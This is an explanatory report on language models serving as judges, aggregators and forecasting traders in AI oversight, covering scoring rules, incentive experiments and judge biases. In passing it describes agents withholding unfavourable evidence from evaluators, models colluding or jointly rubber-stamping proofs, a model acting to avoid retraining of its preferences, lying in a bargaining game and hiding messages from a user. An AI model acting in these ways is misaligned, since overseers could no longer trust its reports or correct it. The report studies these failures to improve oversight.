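# Language Models as Judges, Aggregators and Market Participants in AI Oversight

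## What does it mean to use a language model as part of an oversight system?

An oversight system is the set of people, models and rules used to check an AI system's work and decide whether to accept an answer, correct it, block an action, or reward the system in training. The AI model being checked is called the agent. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text that respond to text with text. They now produce work so long and specialised that a person often cannot check it alone. Researchers have therefore proposed using other language models to do part of the checking.

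In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledged that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. On 26 October 2026, the company announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. The proof is 1,147 pages long. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI withheld it while a committee of five physicists decided whether they found it convincing.

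### Three posts for a second model

The committee could ask another language model to act as a judge, which reads the proof and gives a verdict, a score or a probability that it is correct. People already use models this way informally. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 largely AI-written mathematical manuscripts. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, about the results, and it described at least one of the prominent ones as "a serious hallucination". The verdict may well be right, but without a measured error rate for such verdicts, a reader cannot tell how much weight to give it.

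The model could instead act as an aggregator, which turns several reports into one estimate. Reports on a long proof, for example, are likely to be of different kinds. One specialist finds no error in the chapter she knows, another gives up because the prose is too hard to follow, a proof-checking program accepts half of the lemmas, and two model judges disagree. A fixed rule such as a majority vote can combine these verdicts, but it ignores what each reporter looked at and whether two of them relied on the same passage. A language model can read the reports and, in principle, take both into account.

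As a market participant, or trader, the model would stake something on whether the proof will turn out to be correct. Todasco (2025) ran a small pilot of this kind in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*. Three models forecast whether each of six other models would answer 100 mathematics and logic questions correctly. They saw the question and a short description of the answering model, but not its answer. In half of the runs they also staked between 1 and 100,000 units of an invented currency on each forecast. Of the 170 bets of 40,000 units or more, 168 were right, compared with 74% of the bets of 1,000 units or less, so the size of the stake conveyed a level of confidence that a yes or no alone would not. The forecasting was fairly easy, though, because four of the answering models got at least 90% of the questions right and the other two got 22% and 38%, so many of the most confident bets needed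 little insight.

### Ground truth and the scoring of forecasts

Todasco could settle every bet because a program had computed the answers beforehand. Those answers were ground truth, meaning correct answers known independently of any judge. The closest equivalent in research mathematics is a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of an argument. About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October release came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers had to find the mistakes in the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

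Even a Lean proof can verify something other than the text a supervisor is reading. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, together with a Lean version. Hindustan Times reported that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a valid solution, but the Lean check does not cover the paper's argument, which somebody still has to check.

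When ground truth becomes available, a designer can use it to reward honest probabilities. A scoring rule assigns a number to a reported probability based on the eventual outcome. The rule is proper if reporting the probability one actually believes gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) traces the idea to a formalisation by McCarthy in 1956.

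The log score is one strictly proper rule. It is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Scores are zero or below, and higher is better. Suppose a model's evidence supports a probability of 0.7 that a proof is correct.

| Reported probability | Score if the proof is correct | Score if it is wrong | Expected score at a true belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
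| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | −0.357 | −1.204 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.765 |

Reporting 0.9 instead of the honest 0.7 raises the score a little if the proof is correct and lowers it much more if the proof is wrong. With a 30% chance that the proof is wrong, the honest report has the higher expected score. The same is true of any belief. If q is the true probability and r is the report, the expected score is q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r). Its slope in r, q/r − (1 − q)/(1 − r), is positive below r = q, zero at r = q and negative above it, so the expected score is highest when the report equals the true probability.

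Many payment rules that look reasonable lack this property. A designer might pay a forecaster the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster's true belief is 0.7 and it reports r, its expected payment is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 1, so it does best by claiming to be certain. Todasco's even-odds bets have a similar flaw. A trader interested only in its expected balance would bet as much as the limits allowed on its surest forecasts and the minimum on everything else. The graded stakes that Todasco observed came from how these models happen to bet, not from the payment rule.

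A proper score can also misdirect a model when it is only part of the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) considers a model that chooses both an answer and a confidence in it, and gets one point for a correct answer in addition to its score. With the log score, an answer that has an even chance of being right, reported with honest confidence, gets 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193 on average. A wrong answer reported with a probability of zero gets 0, so the model does better by being wrong on purpose. The Brier score, which penalises the squared error of the probability, avoids this problem because the expected reward for an honestly reported answer is the square of its chance of being right, so the answer more likely to be right always has the higher expected reward.

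Agents mostly produce prose, which a numerical rule cannot score directly. Wu and Hartline (2024), in *Elicitation GPT*, used a language model to make such text scorable in a university course where students review one another's homework. The model drew a list of points from the instructors' reviews, which served as ground truth, and coded each student's review as agreeing with a point, disagreeing with it or not addressing it. A proper scoring rule then scored the codes. These scores matched the students' overall grades better than the instructor's own marks for the reviews did. Honest reviewing is a student's best strategy only if the model codes the text correctly. Wu and Hartline also assume that a reviewer either knows a point or has no information about it beyond how common such mistakes are.

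### When the agent knows more than the evaluator

Without ground truth, a designer has to rely on somebody's opinion of the answer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's answers and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. A rating can reflect only what the rater knows. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) connects this weakness to information asymmetry, a long-standing problem in economics. The seller of a used car knows its faults and the buyer does not, so the buyer bases the offer on how the car appears. In oversight, the agent knows things relevant to the verdict that the judge does not.

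Alignment researchers call the resulting problem scalable oversight. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The change matters because hiring more reviewers can make up for a lack of time but may not make up for a lack of understanding.

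The asymmetry remains even if the evaluator reads everything the agent offers, because the agent chooses what to offer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which a buyer of information thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. The seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise her estimate to 0.4, but both together would raise it only to 0.2. If she values information by how much she expects it to improve her log score, judging by her new belief, she values the first fact alone at about 0.31 and the pair at about 0.04. The seller therefore earns more by leaving out the second fact, even though everything he tells her is true. An agent whose training depends on ratings has the same incentive to present a lemma that checks out and omit an unverified assumption.

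Experiments with people suggest that judges often go wrong this way. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues in which a judge questioned a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half of the time. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Several protocols, including debate between two models, try to counter this. Most of the evidence on them comes from research settings, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

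### Two demands on the model

In any oversight role, a model has to find the relevant evidence, read it correctly and weigh it. It also has to respond to the reward as the designer intended, whether that reward is a promise in a prompt, a payoff built into the task or a signal used in training. A capable judge whose reward depends on pleasing the author of a proof may spot an error and approve the proof anyway. An honest judge that cannot follow the proof is no more useful, but the two problems need different fixes.

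In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize a closely related distinction for models that search news archives and forecast events. They compare the probability that the whole archive supports, the probability that the articles the model found support, and the probability that the model reports. If these are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the step from 0.9 to 0.7 contributes to what they call the information gap, and the step from 0.7 to 0.5 contributes to the reporting gap. Under a strictly proper score, a model's expected shortfall from the ideal forecast is exactly the sum of the two gaps. A model that misreads an article will also report the wrong number, so the reporting gap does not purely measure how a model responds to rewards.

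OpenForecaster, an earlier training method that Ye and colleagues used for comparison, illustrates a failure to gather information. It trains a model on preselected articles. When the resulting model had to search for itself, it made 8.3 tool calls per forecast, against 12.4 for the same model without the training. Ye and colleagues suggest that its forecasts therefore rested on less evidence, whatever it had learned about reporting probabilities. They did not test that explanation directly for OpenForecaster, but they did separate searching from reporting in their own system by swapping articles between models. Most of the gain they measured came from reporting. Given the same articles, their trained model improved on the untrained model's Brier score of roughly 0.70 by about 0.06 (lower is better). When the forecasting model stayed the same, replacing the articles found by the untrained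 model with those found by the trained model improved the score by only 0.011 to 0.016.

The opposite failure came from a detail of the training algorithm. In the method that Ye and colleagues used, a model makes several attempts at each question, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. This spread depends on which outcome occurred, so the division gives some outcomes more weight than others. If 0.7 is the right probability and the model's reports cluster closely around it, the formula that Ye and colleagues derive implies that training with the Brier score pulls the reports towards roughly 0.84, and once they reach 0.84, towards 0.92. In their experiments, the division made the probabilities steadily worse, mainly through overconfidence, but the model picked the right outcome about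 as often as before, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the problem.

### Incentive compatibility and the link with economics

A proper scoring rule applies to a single forecaster predicting an outcome it cannot influence. In many oversight schemes, one model's reward depends on what other models report. The designer then needs the mechanism to be incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting is an equilibrium, so no model gains by misreporting when all the others report honestly.

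Suppose two models each read a proof and earn a point if their verdicts match. Half of the proofs are correct, and each model independently judges a proof correctly 80% of the time. A model that thinks the proof is correct should expect an honest partner to agree with probability 0.68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so honesty is its best reply and the scheme is incentive compatible. But both models could also approve every proof without reading it, which is another equilibrium and earns them more points because their verdicts always match. Incentive compatibility therefore guarantees that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that the models will settle on it.

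It also assumes that the participants care about the payoff the designer specified, can work out which report serves them best, and act independently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, examines these assumptions in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory*. Standard equilibrium calculations assume that participants have unlimited computing power, which no language model has. Economists usually take a person's preferences as given, but training can change a model's preferences in response to what it did earlier, and a model aware of this might act to avoid the change. Models may also be able to collude in ways that people cannot, for instance by showing one another their code or reasoning.

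These problems have brought economists and alignment researchers together. Economists have spent decades studying what an informed party will reveal to an uninformed one, and how to design contracts for an employee whose actions the employer cannot observe. Some of their results apply only in part to AI. AISI cites a finding by Carroll (2015) that simple contracts paying a fixed share of output are optimal when the employer does not know everything the worker might do. The proof assumes that the worker cannot do the employer severe harm, such as through sabotage, but severe harm is the case a designer most needs to cover for a powerful AI agent. The Alignment Project's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* offers this agenda to researchers applying for a share of a fund of over £15 million. One problem it leaves open is how to define independence between models precisely enough for a scheme that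 relies on several of them to work.

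## Do language models respond to incentives?

Incentive compatibility assumes that participants act on the payoff the designer offers. Whether language models do so depends on what counts as an incentive, and researchers use the word in three different ways.

A promise in the prompt is a sentence such as "You will earn a bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer". Nobody pays the model, and nothing else about the task changes. A payoff built into the task is a score, balance or penalty that depends on the model's actions under the task's rules, so the model can work out which action earns more. A training reward is a number that a training algorithm uses to adjust the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its behaviour. The model does not have to know the reward exists for training to make higher-reward attempts more likely, and the change remains after training ends.

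A mechanism's theorem may assume one kind of incentive while its experiment supplies another. Suppose a designer proves that honesty is the best strategy for reviewers who maximise their expected score, and then tests the scheme by telling a model that it will be paid according to that score. If the model reports honestly, its earlier training may have made it honest regardless of the payment. If it misreports, the promise may have had no effect on it. Neither result is strong evidence about the theorem, which applies to participants who actually maximise the score. Experiments that tell trading models to act strategically have a similar weakness, because they give the models an instruction rather than a payoff.

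### Promises in a prompt

Economists often measure human effort with small, tedious tasks, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table, and vary the pay to see how hard people work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They independently varied whether the prompt promised money and whether it told the model to act as a human participant, and they added a neutral prompt as a control.

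| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 68.5% |
| No payment | 68.1% |
| $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |
| Human persona, no payment | 68.6% |
| Human persona, $0.50 per correct answer | 68.6% |

Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt, which gives 3,680 answers per row. With that many answers, chance can easily produce a difference of a percentage point between two rows. The experiment therefore rules out a large effect of the promise but not a gain of one or two points. Some of the p-values Belotti and colleagues report are greater than 1, which is impossible, so the averages are better evidence than the significance tests.

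Belotti and colleagues checked whether the average hid effects that cancelled out, with some models improving and others getting worse, and found no pattern. For most combinations of model and task, the promise changed accuracy by no more than ten percentage points in either direction, or two answers out of 20. Some tasks left plenty of room for improvement. Every model added the numbers correctly every time under the neutral prompt, but average accuracy was only 25% on Sudoku puzzles and 27% on counting zeros.

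Many of these models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and the chain can be longer or shorter. Belotti and colleagues therefore go too far when they explain the result by saying that a model has no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. The experiment left little room for differences in reasoning length to matter, since it counted any response of more than 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words), reasoning included, as wrong. All five prompts also instructed the model to be as accurate as possible, so the promise of money only added a reason to follow that instruction.

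Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, found that promising a model a reward can raise the motivation it reports without improving its work. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate their motivation for 1,305 tasks on a scale up to 100. In separate sessions the models did the tasks, and GPT-4o graded the results on a seven-point scale. Adding the sentence "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward" raised the average motivation rating from 75.2 to 82.4, but the average grade fell from 5.41 to 5.22, with a drop for all five models. A prefix that threatened the loss of money raised the average rating to 91.3 and made the answers 5% longer, but their average grade was 5.18.

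Nahum and colleagues conclude that models behave as if they have motivation, partly because tasks that models rated higher also tended to get higher grades (a correlation of about 0.33). But this correlation compares different tasks, including counting to a billion and physical actions that no language model can perform. There is reason to rate such tasks low, and any model will do them badly. The relevant evidence on incentives comes from an experiment that kept the task the same and changed the prefix, testing eight prefixes meant to motivate on five models. Only one of the 40 combinations, a competition prefix given to Gemini 2.0 Flash, raised the overall grade by a statistically significant amount.

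The promise of money did affect which task the models chose. When Nahum and colleagues offered two tasks and attached the $1,000 promise to one, the models chose that one 81% of the time, compared with 50% when neither carried a promise. The researchers stopped each model before it began the chosen task, so no model had to do the work it chose. An overseer's promise of money might therefore lead a model to choose one review assignment over another without improving the review itself.

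A thousand dollars may be a poor test, because a language model has no obvious use for money. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) therefore looked for outcomes that each model already favoured. They asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving the lives of people from one country or another, or enacting one policy or another. From these choices they fitted a number, called a utility, for each outcome. The larger the gap between two utilities, the more likely the model is to choose the outcome with the higher one. The utilities correctly predicted 94% of the choices not used in the fitting, so the models' preferences were at least consistent.

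Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. In each prompt, they told the model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its piece won a competition. The prompts came in matched pairs that differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. A panel of three model judges, which could not see the promised outcome, compared the two pieces in both orders. Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

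Several checks make this null result more convincing. The judges could detect better work, since pieces written with an added exhortation to perform well won 76.8% of the time. The models also did not ignore the text about consequences, since pieces written for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no stated cause. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing an essay produced larger differences in quality. However, the exhortation also made the essays, abstracts and incident reports longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer pieces, so 76.8% may overstate the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models because of the cost.

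These experiments suggest that the wording of a prompt can change how well a model works, mainly through what it asks for. An instruction to take care is more likely to improve a review than a promise of payment. The results for harmful causes also suggest that a model judging an answer may do worse work if it objects to the consequences of its verdict, and that the person reading the verdict might not notice.

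### Payoffs built into the task

*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) put a payoff that the model could calculate into the rules of a bargaining game between two copies of the same model. Each copy has a private value for a pot of 100 tokens and states a value to the other. The rules divide the pot in proportion to the stated values. If the true values are 1 and 100 and both copies are honest, the first receives about one token. If it claims 100 as well, it receives 50. The researchers subtracted an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating the value. At 80 the most tempting lie roughly broke even, and at 250 any lie would reduce the payoff.

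Five of the six models wrote out reasoning before acting, and these five almost stopped lying at the highest penalty. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed. It lied less often overall than Claude Opus 4.7 (9.5% versus 11.9% of the time), so a designer who compared only overall lying rates would have missed that the penalty barely affected Llama. Zaman and colleagues think Llama did not work through the trade-off, but they could not establish that the lack of reasoning was the cause because the experiment included only one model that did not write out its reasoning.

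They also tested the models in five other environments, where the incentive was a statement about points or performance. The table gives the average strength of the response, ignoring its direction. The measure is a standardised slope, which shows how steeply the measured behaviour changed as the incentive went from none to moderate to high.

| Environment | What the model stood to gain or lose | Response |
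|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | A numerical penalty in the payoff rules | 0.250 |
| Committee | Points if the candidate it secretly favours does well | 0.181 |
| Inbox triage | A good evaluation for keeping a user's attention on core work | 0.079 |
| Village commons | A bonus for its final balance of tokens | 0.054 |
| Debate | Points for moving jurors towards its side | 0.014 |
| Sales | Points for each sale | 0.010 |

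Zaman and colleagues conclude that verbal incentives have no effect unless the structure of the task backs them up, but their data support a weaker conclusion. They classify the committee task's incentive as binding, but the models in it received only a sentence promising points, as in the sales task. That leaves bargaining as the only environment with a numerical payoff, and it differs from the others in many other ways. They also warn that the sizes of slopes from different environments are not directly comparable, but their contrast between binding and verbal incentives depends on comparing them.

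The averages also hide differences between models. In the inbox task, the model had a hidden instruction to keep messages on a certain topic from the user. Two of the six models, Gemini 3.1 Pro (slope 0.203) and Grok 4 (0.187), responded clearly to the promise of a good evaluation, while GPT-5.5 had a slope of zero. A designer could not safely assume that a sentence about performance will not affect a given model's behaviour. The bargaining result is firmer, because the penalty changed while the game stayed the same. It shows that some current models adjust to a payoff they can calculate.

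Todasco's forecasting pilot also built a payoff into its rules. Models staked an invented currency on whether other models would answer correctly. Each model's balance rose and fell with its bets and limited what it could stake in the next round. Forecasts were right 81.5% of the time with stakes and 79.1% without, but with nine runs of each kind, this difference could have arisen by chance (p = 0.089). Models with stakes improved more over the four rounds, by 12.0 percentage points compared with 2.9, but they also started lower, at 75.3% compared with 79.4%.

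Even a clear difference would have had several possible causes. Todasco told the models with stakes to maximise their balance and the others to be accurate, and only the models with stakes saw their gains and losses after each round. The more useful result was that larger bets were more often right, but timing may explain part of that pattern. The average balance grew from 1 million units to 4.3 million by the last round, so the models could place larger bets just when their forecasts had become more accurate. Todasco also did not ask any model to state its confidence, so the pilot cannot show that stakes reveal more than a plain question would.

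### Attitudes to fairness, time and risk

A model may respond to payoffs without maximising its own expected payoff. Most theorems about mechanisms assume that participants do maximise it. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve staff working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) inferred the preferences of ten openly available models from their choices. In one experiment, the model chose what share of a pot of money to offer another player, who could not punish a low offer. A purely selfish player would offer nothing. Gemma 3 offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered close to nothing, but most of the others often offered close to half.

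To measure this tendency, Cook and colleagues fitted a standard equation. If a player offers a share p of the pot, up to half, the value to that player is (1 − p) − α(1 − 2p). The first term is the share the player keeps, and α measures how much it dislikes getting more than the other player. Raising the offer changes the value at a rate of 2α − 1, so a player with α above 0.5 prefers an equal split and one with α below 0.5 prefers to keep everything, apart from random variation. The estimate for Microsoft's Phi 4 was about 1.48. Cook and colleagues compared this with an analysis of experiments with people, which gave about 0.42.

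These preferences depended heavily on how the researchers described the game. With identical payoffs, Mistral Small 3.1 offered almost nothing when it advised the player and about 43 percentage points more when it took the player's role. A mechanism tested on models acting as advisers could therefore work quite differently when the same models act for themselves. To measure time preferences, Cook and colleagues simulated a job search in which a worker either accepts a wage offer or waits for a better one. The choice reveals a discount factor, which is how much a later payoff is worth compared with an immediate one. The models' choices fitted a single set of preferences less consistently in the job search than in the sharing game.

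Cook and colleagues cite experiments by Jia and colleagues (2024) in which models choosing between lotteries were risk-averse. A risk-averse participant prefers a certain payment to a gamble with the same average payout. This matters for oversight because a proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the participant maximises its expected score.

One version of the Brier score gives a reward of 1 minus the squared error. A model that assigns probability 0.7 to a proof being correct and reports r receives 1 − (1 − r)² if the proof is correct and 1 − r² if it is wrong. An honest report of 0.7 gives rewards of 0.91 and 0.51. Moving the report towards 0.5 brings the two rewards closer together, and a risk-averse model will accept a lower average reward for that. If its utility is the square root of the reward, its best report is about 0.65. When it assigns probability 0.9, its best report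 is about 0.83. A supervisor who sees 0.83 cannot tell whether that is the probability the model assigns or a lower report made to avoid a very low reward.

A designer can remove this distortion by rewarding participants with a chance to win a fixed prize, so that a score of 0.91 gives a 91% chance. Because the only outcomes are winning and not winning, a participant that maximises expected utility wants the highest average chance of winning, whatever its attitude to risk. The participant must still want the prize and weight outcomes by their actual probabilities. Jia and colleagues also found that models give small probabilities too much weight, so models may not meet the second requirement.

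Caution can be useful to the designer under other payment rules. At even odds, a bettor that cares only about its expected balance has no reason to match its stakes to its confidence. If it instead maximizes the expected logarithm of its balance, its best stake on a single bet is a fraction 2p − 1 of the balance, where p is its chance of being right. That is 20% of the balance at 60% confidence and 80% at 90% confidence. Todasco's models scaled their bets to their confidence in roughly this way, although the pilot does not establish why.

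### Rewards that change the model

The usual training algorithms raise the probability of whatever behaviour earns a higher average reward, whether or not the model wants anything, so the designer has to work out which behaviour that is. For example, many tests of factual knowledge give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average by guessing and nothing by abstaining, and guessing has the higher average score whenever the chance of being right is above zero.

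*TruthRL* (Wei et al., 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is better than abstaining only when p is above 50%.

| Chance of being right | Average for answering, wrong answers score 0 | Average for answering, wrong answers score −1 | Abstaining |
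|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 |

The model does not have to calculate any of this, because the training, like Ye and colleagues' method, strengthens attempts that score above their group's average. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question it cannot answer, three of them wrong and one an abstention. Under the two-level reward all four score 0, so training favours none of them. Under the three-level reward the average is −0.75, and the abstention, at 0, becomes more likely. If the model instead gets a question right three times and wrong once, the average is 0.5, and an abstention would score below it. The model's success rate on each question thus determines whether training favours answering it.

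Wei and colleagues report that this training reduced hallucinations (false answers) by 28.9% and improved truthfulness by 21.1% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on four sets of knowledge questions. The improvement held for both Qwen and Llama models, with and without retrieved documents. This is better evidence that incentives work than any of the results on promises, because the reward changed what the models did on the task.

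This reward still elicits less information than a proper scoring rule would. A model that follows it perfectly answers whether its confidence is 51% or 99%, and a reader who sees only the answer cannot tell which. The 50% threshold also suits only tasks in which a wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains. If a correct answer gains one point and a wrong answer loses c points, answering has a positive expected score when p is above c/(1 + c). For example, if approving a flawed proof is nine times as bad as approving a sound one is good, the threshold would be 90%.

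### From a training reward to behaviour in use

Training a model in this way does not establish that it has the goal of maximising its score, or that it will go on maximising it after training, because several rules can earn the same reward on the training questions. The model might have learned to estimate its chance of being right and abstain below 50%, or to abstain on the types of question it used to get wrong, such as those about obscure dates. The two rules would be hard to tell apart on familiar questions. On a subject absent from training, the second could lead the model to answer confidently even when it is likely to be wrong.

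A third possibility is that the model pursues the score itself. A designer could test for this by changing the payoff after training. If the prompt says that a wrong answer loses three points, a model that maximises its score should abstain when its confidence is below 75%, while a model that has only learned to abstain below 50% will keep using that threshold. The bargaining experiment varied a stated penalty in much this way, and five of the six models adjusted to it. This shows that those five can act on a payoff described in the prompt, but not that they were still pursuing the rewards used to train them.

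Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, observed such a gap in a simpler system. They trained agents on a video game that rewarded them for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents could still play competently, but they had learned to go to the end of the level rather than to the coin.

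The same uncertainty applies to models that do oversight work. An auditor trained with a bonus for each genuine error it finds might learn either to look for errors or to report the kinds of passages that contained errors in the training documents. Either habit could be useful, since it can keep working when no reward is offered. But the second could fail on a new type of document, and we couldn't tell from the reward formula or a good score at the end of training which habit the model had learned.

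Results from one task are also a poor guide to another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated others once the prompt allowed it, and the rankings in the first five environments had an average correlation of only 0.055. The rankings for debate and sales were negatively correlated, at −0.54. Six models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, but the lack of agreement is a reason to test a trained overseer on the work it will do, with payoffs and documents that differ from those in its training.

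## How reliable are language models as judges?

A judge can respond to its reward as the designer intended and still give the wrong verdict. When people call a judge reliable, they may mean that it gives the same verdict a second time (repeatability), that its verdicts match those of human raters (agreement), or that its verdicts are correct (validity). A model that always chose the first of two answers would be perfectly repeatable, but if the answers were in random order, it would be right only half the time.

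Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take this distinction from measurement theory, which social scientists use to assess tests and surveys. Random errors vary between measurements and make a test less repeatable, while systematic errors recur and make it less valid. Asking a judge the same question many times averages out the random errors but not the systematic ones.

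### Same question, same verdict?

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare the same 29 pairs of answers 50 times each, with ties allowed. A pair's flip rate, the share of trials that differed from its most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. Most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. The median flip rate was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but each judge had eight pairs above 20%. On one reasoning task the rate reached 56%, so the most common verdict came up in only 44% of trials.

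Some of this variation comes from the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's choice of each word is. Yagubyan used the default of 1 in the main experiment. At a temperature of 0, which should remove the randomness, the flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The remaining flips probably come from small rounding differences on the provider's servers. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) describes a similar pilot with a larger judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at a temperature of 0. The judge compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times. It gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, but on the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. The same model won overall in all ten runs. This instability matters less for deciding which of two models is better than for an overseer deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

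Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, so other comparisons may be more stable. The judges were picking winners between answers that they scored almost equally on average. When they scored each answer separately out of ten, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, while a single score typically varied by about 0.6 points from trial to trial.

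Repeated voting makes a verdict more stable. On average, a single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and a majority of 11 trials matched it 95% of the time. For the less stable half of the pairs, reaching 90% took 15 trials. The experiment had no ground truth, although Yagubyan describes verdicts that depart from the majority as incorrect. Voting recovers the judge's usual opinion more consistently, but does not correct that opinion when it is wrong. The usual opinion also depended on the setup. The two judges agreed on only 22 of the 29 pairs, and rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

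### Position, length and self-preference

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 models at a temperature of 0. It measured position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, by showing each pair of answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would choose the answer shown first half of the time, so the bias is how far a judge's actual rate is from one half.

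Testing only whether a judge repeats its verdicts can miss position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had both the highest test–retest reliability in the study (0.992, where 1 means perfect repeatability) and the highest position bias (0.192, which means that the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time). Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a bias of 0.125. Bias was much lower in Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.002, and Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.004.

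A low average bias can also be misleading, because a judge may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. GPT-4o-mini had a bias of only 0.047, but reversing the order changed 12.7% of its verdicts on the same benchmark and 38% on a harder one. The usual precaution is to ask in both orders and treat a verdict that changes as undecided. This doubles the number of queries and catches only errors that depend on order.

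The evidence on length bias is mixed. For all 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, instead added a fixed, harmless passage of padding to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge they tested, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. The two results do not directly conflict, because the first study compared answers of naturally different lengths and the second padded answers on purpose, as an agent under training pressure could also do. The judges in Zhou and Ackerman's writing experiment also tended to prefer longer pieces, so it is too early to treat length bias as solved.

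Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour text that it, or a closely related model, wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported it in 2024, but neither Norman and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues measured it in current judges. Yagubyan's experiment shows how easily it can be confused with position bias. In 21 of the 29 pairs, GPT-4o-mini usually preferred answer A, which Yagubyan reports as a bias towards the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written every answer A, and GPT-4o every answer B. Yagubyan also states that the order of presentation was random, which would make position an unlikely explanation. Yagubyan acknowledges that self-preference may explain part of the result. Separating the two biases would require answers from unrelated models.

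### Agreement with people is not the same as being right

Norman and colleagues tested their judges on several benchmarks, two of which show the difference between agreement and validity. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons labelled with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, labelled for objective correctness. The percentages below exclude comparisons marked as ties in the reference data.

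| Judge | Position bias | Match with human preference (MT-Bench) | Match with correct answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 82.5% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 | 78.8% | 69.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.057 | 84.1% | 66.4% |
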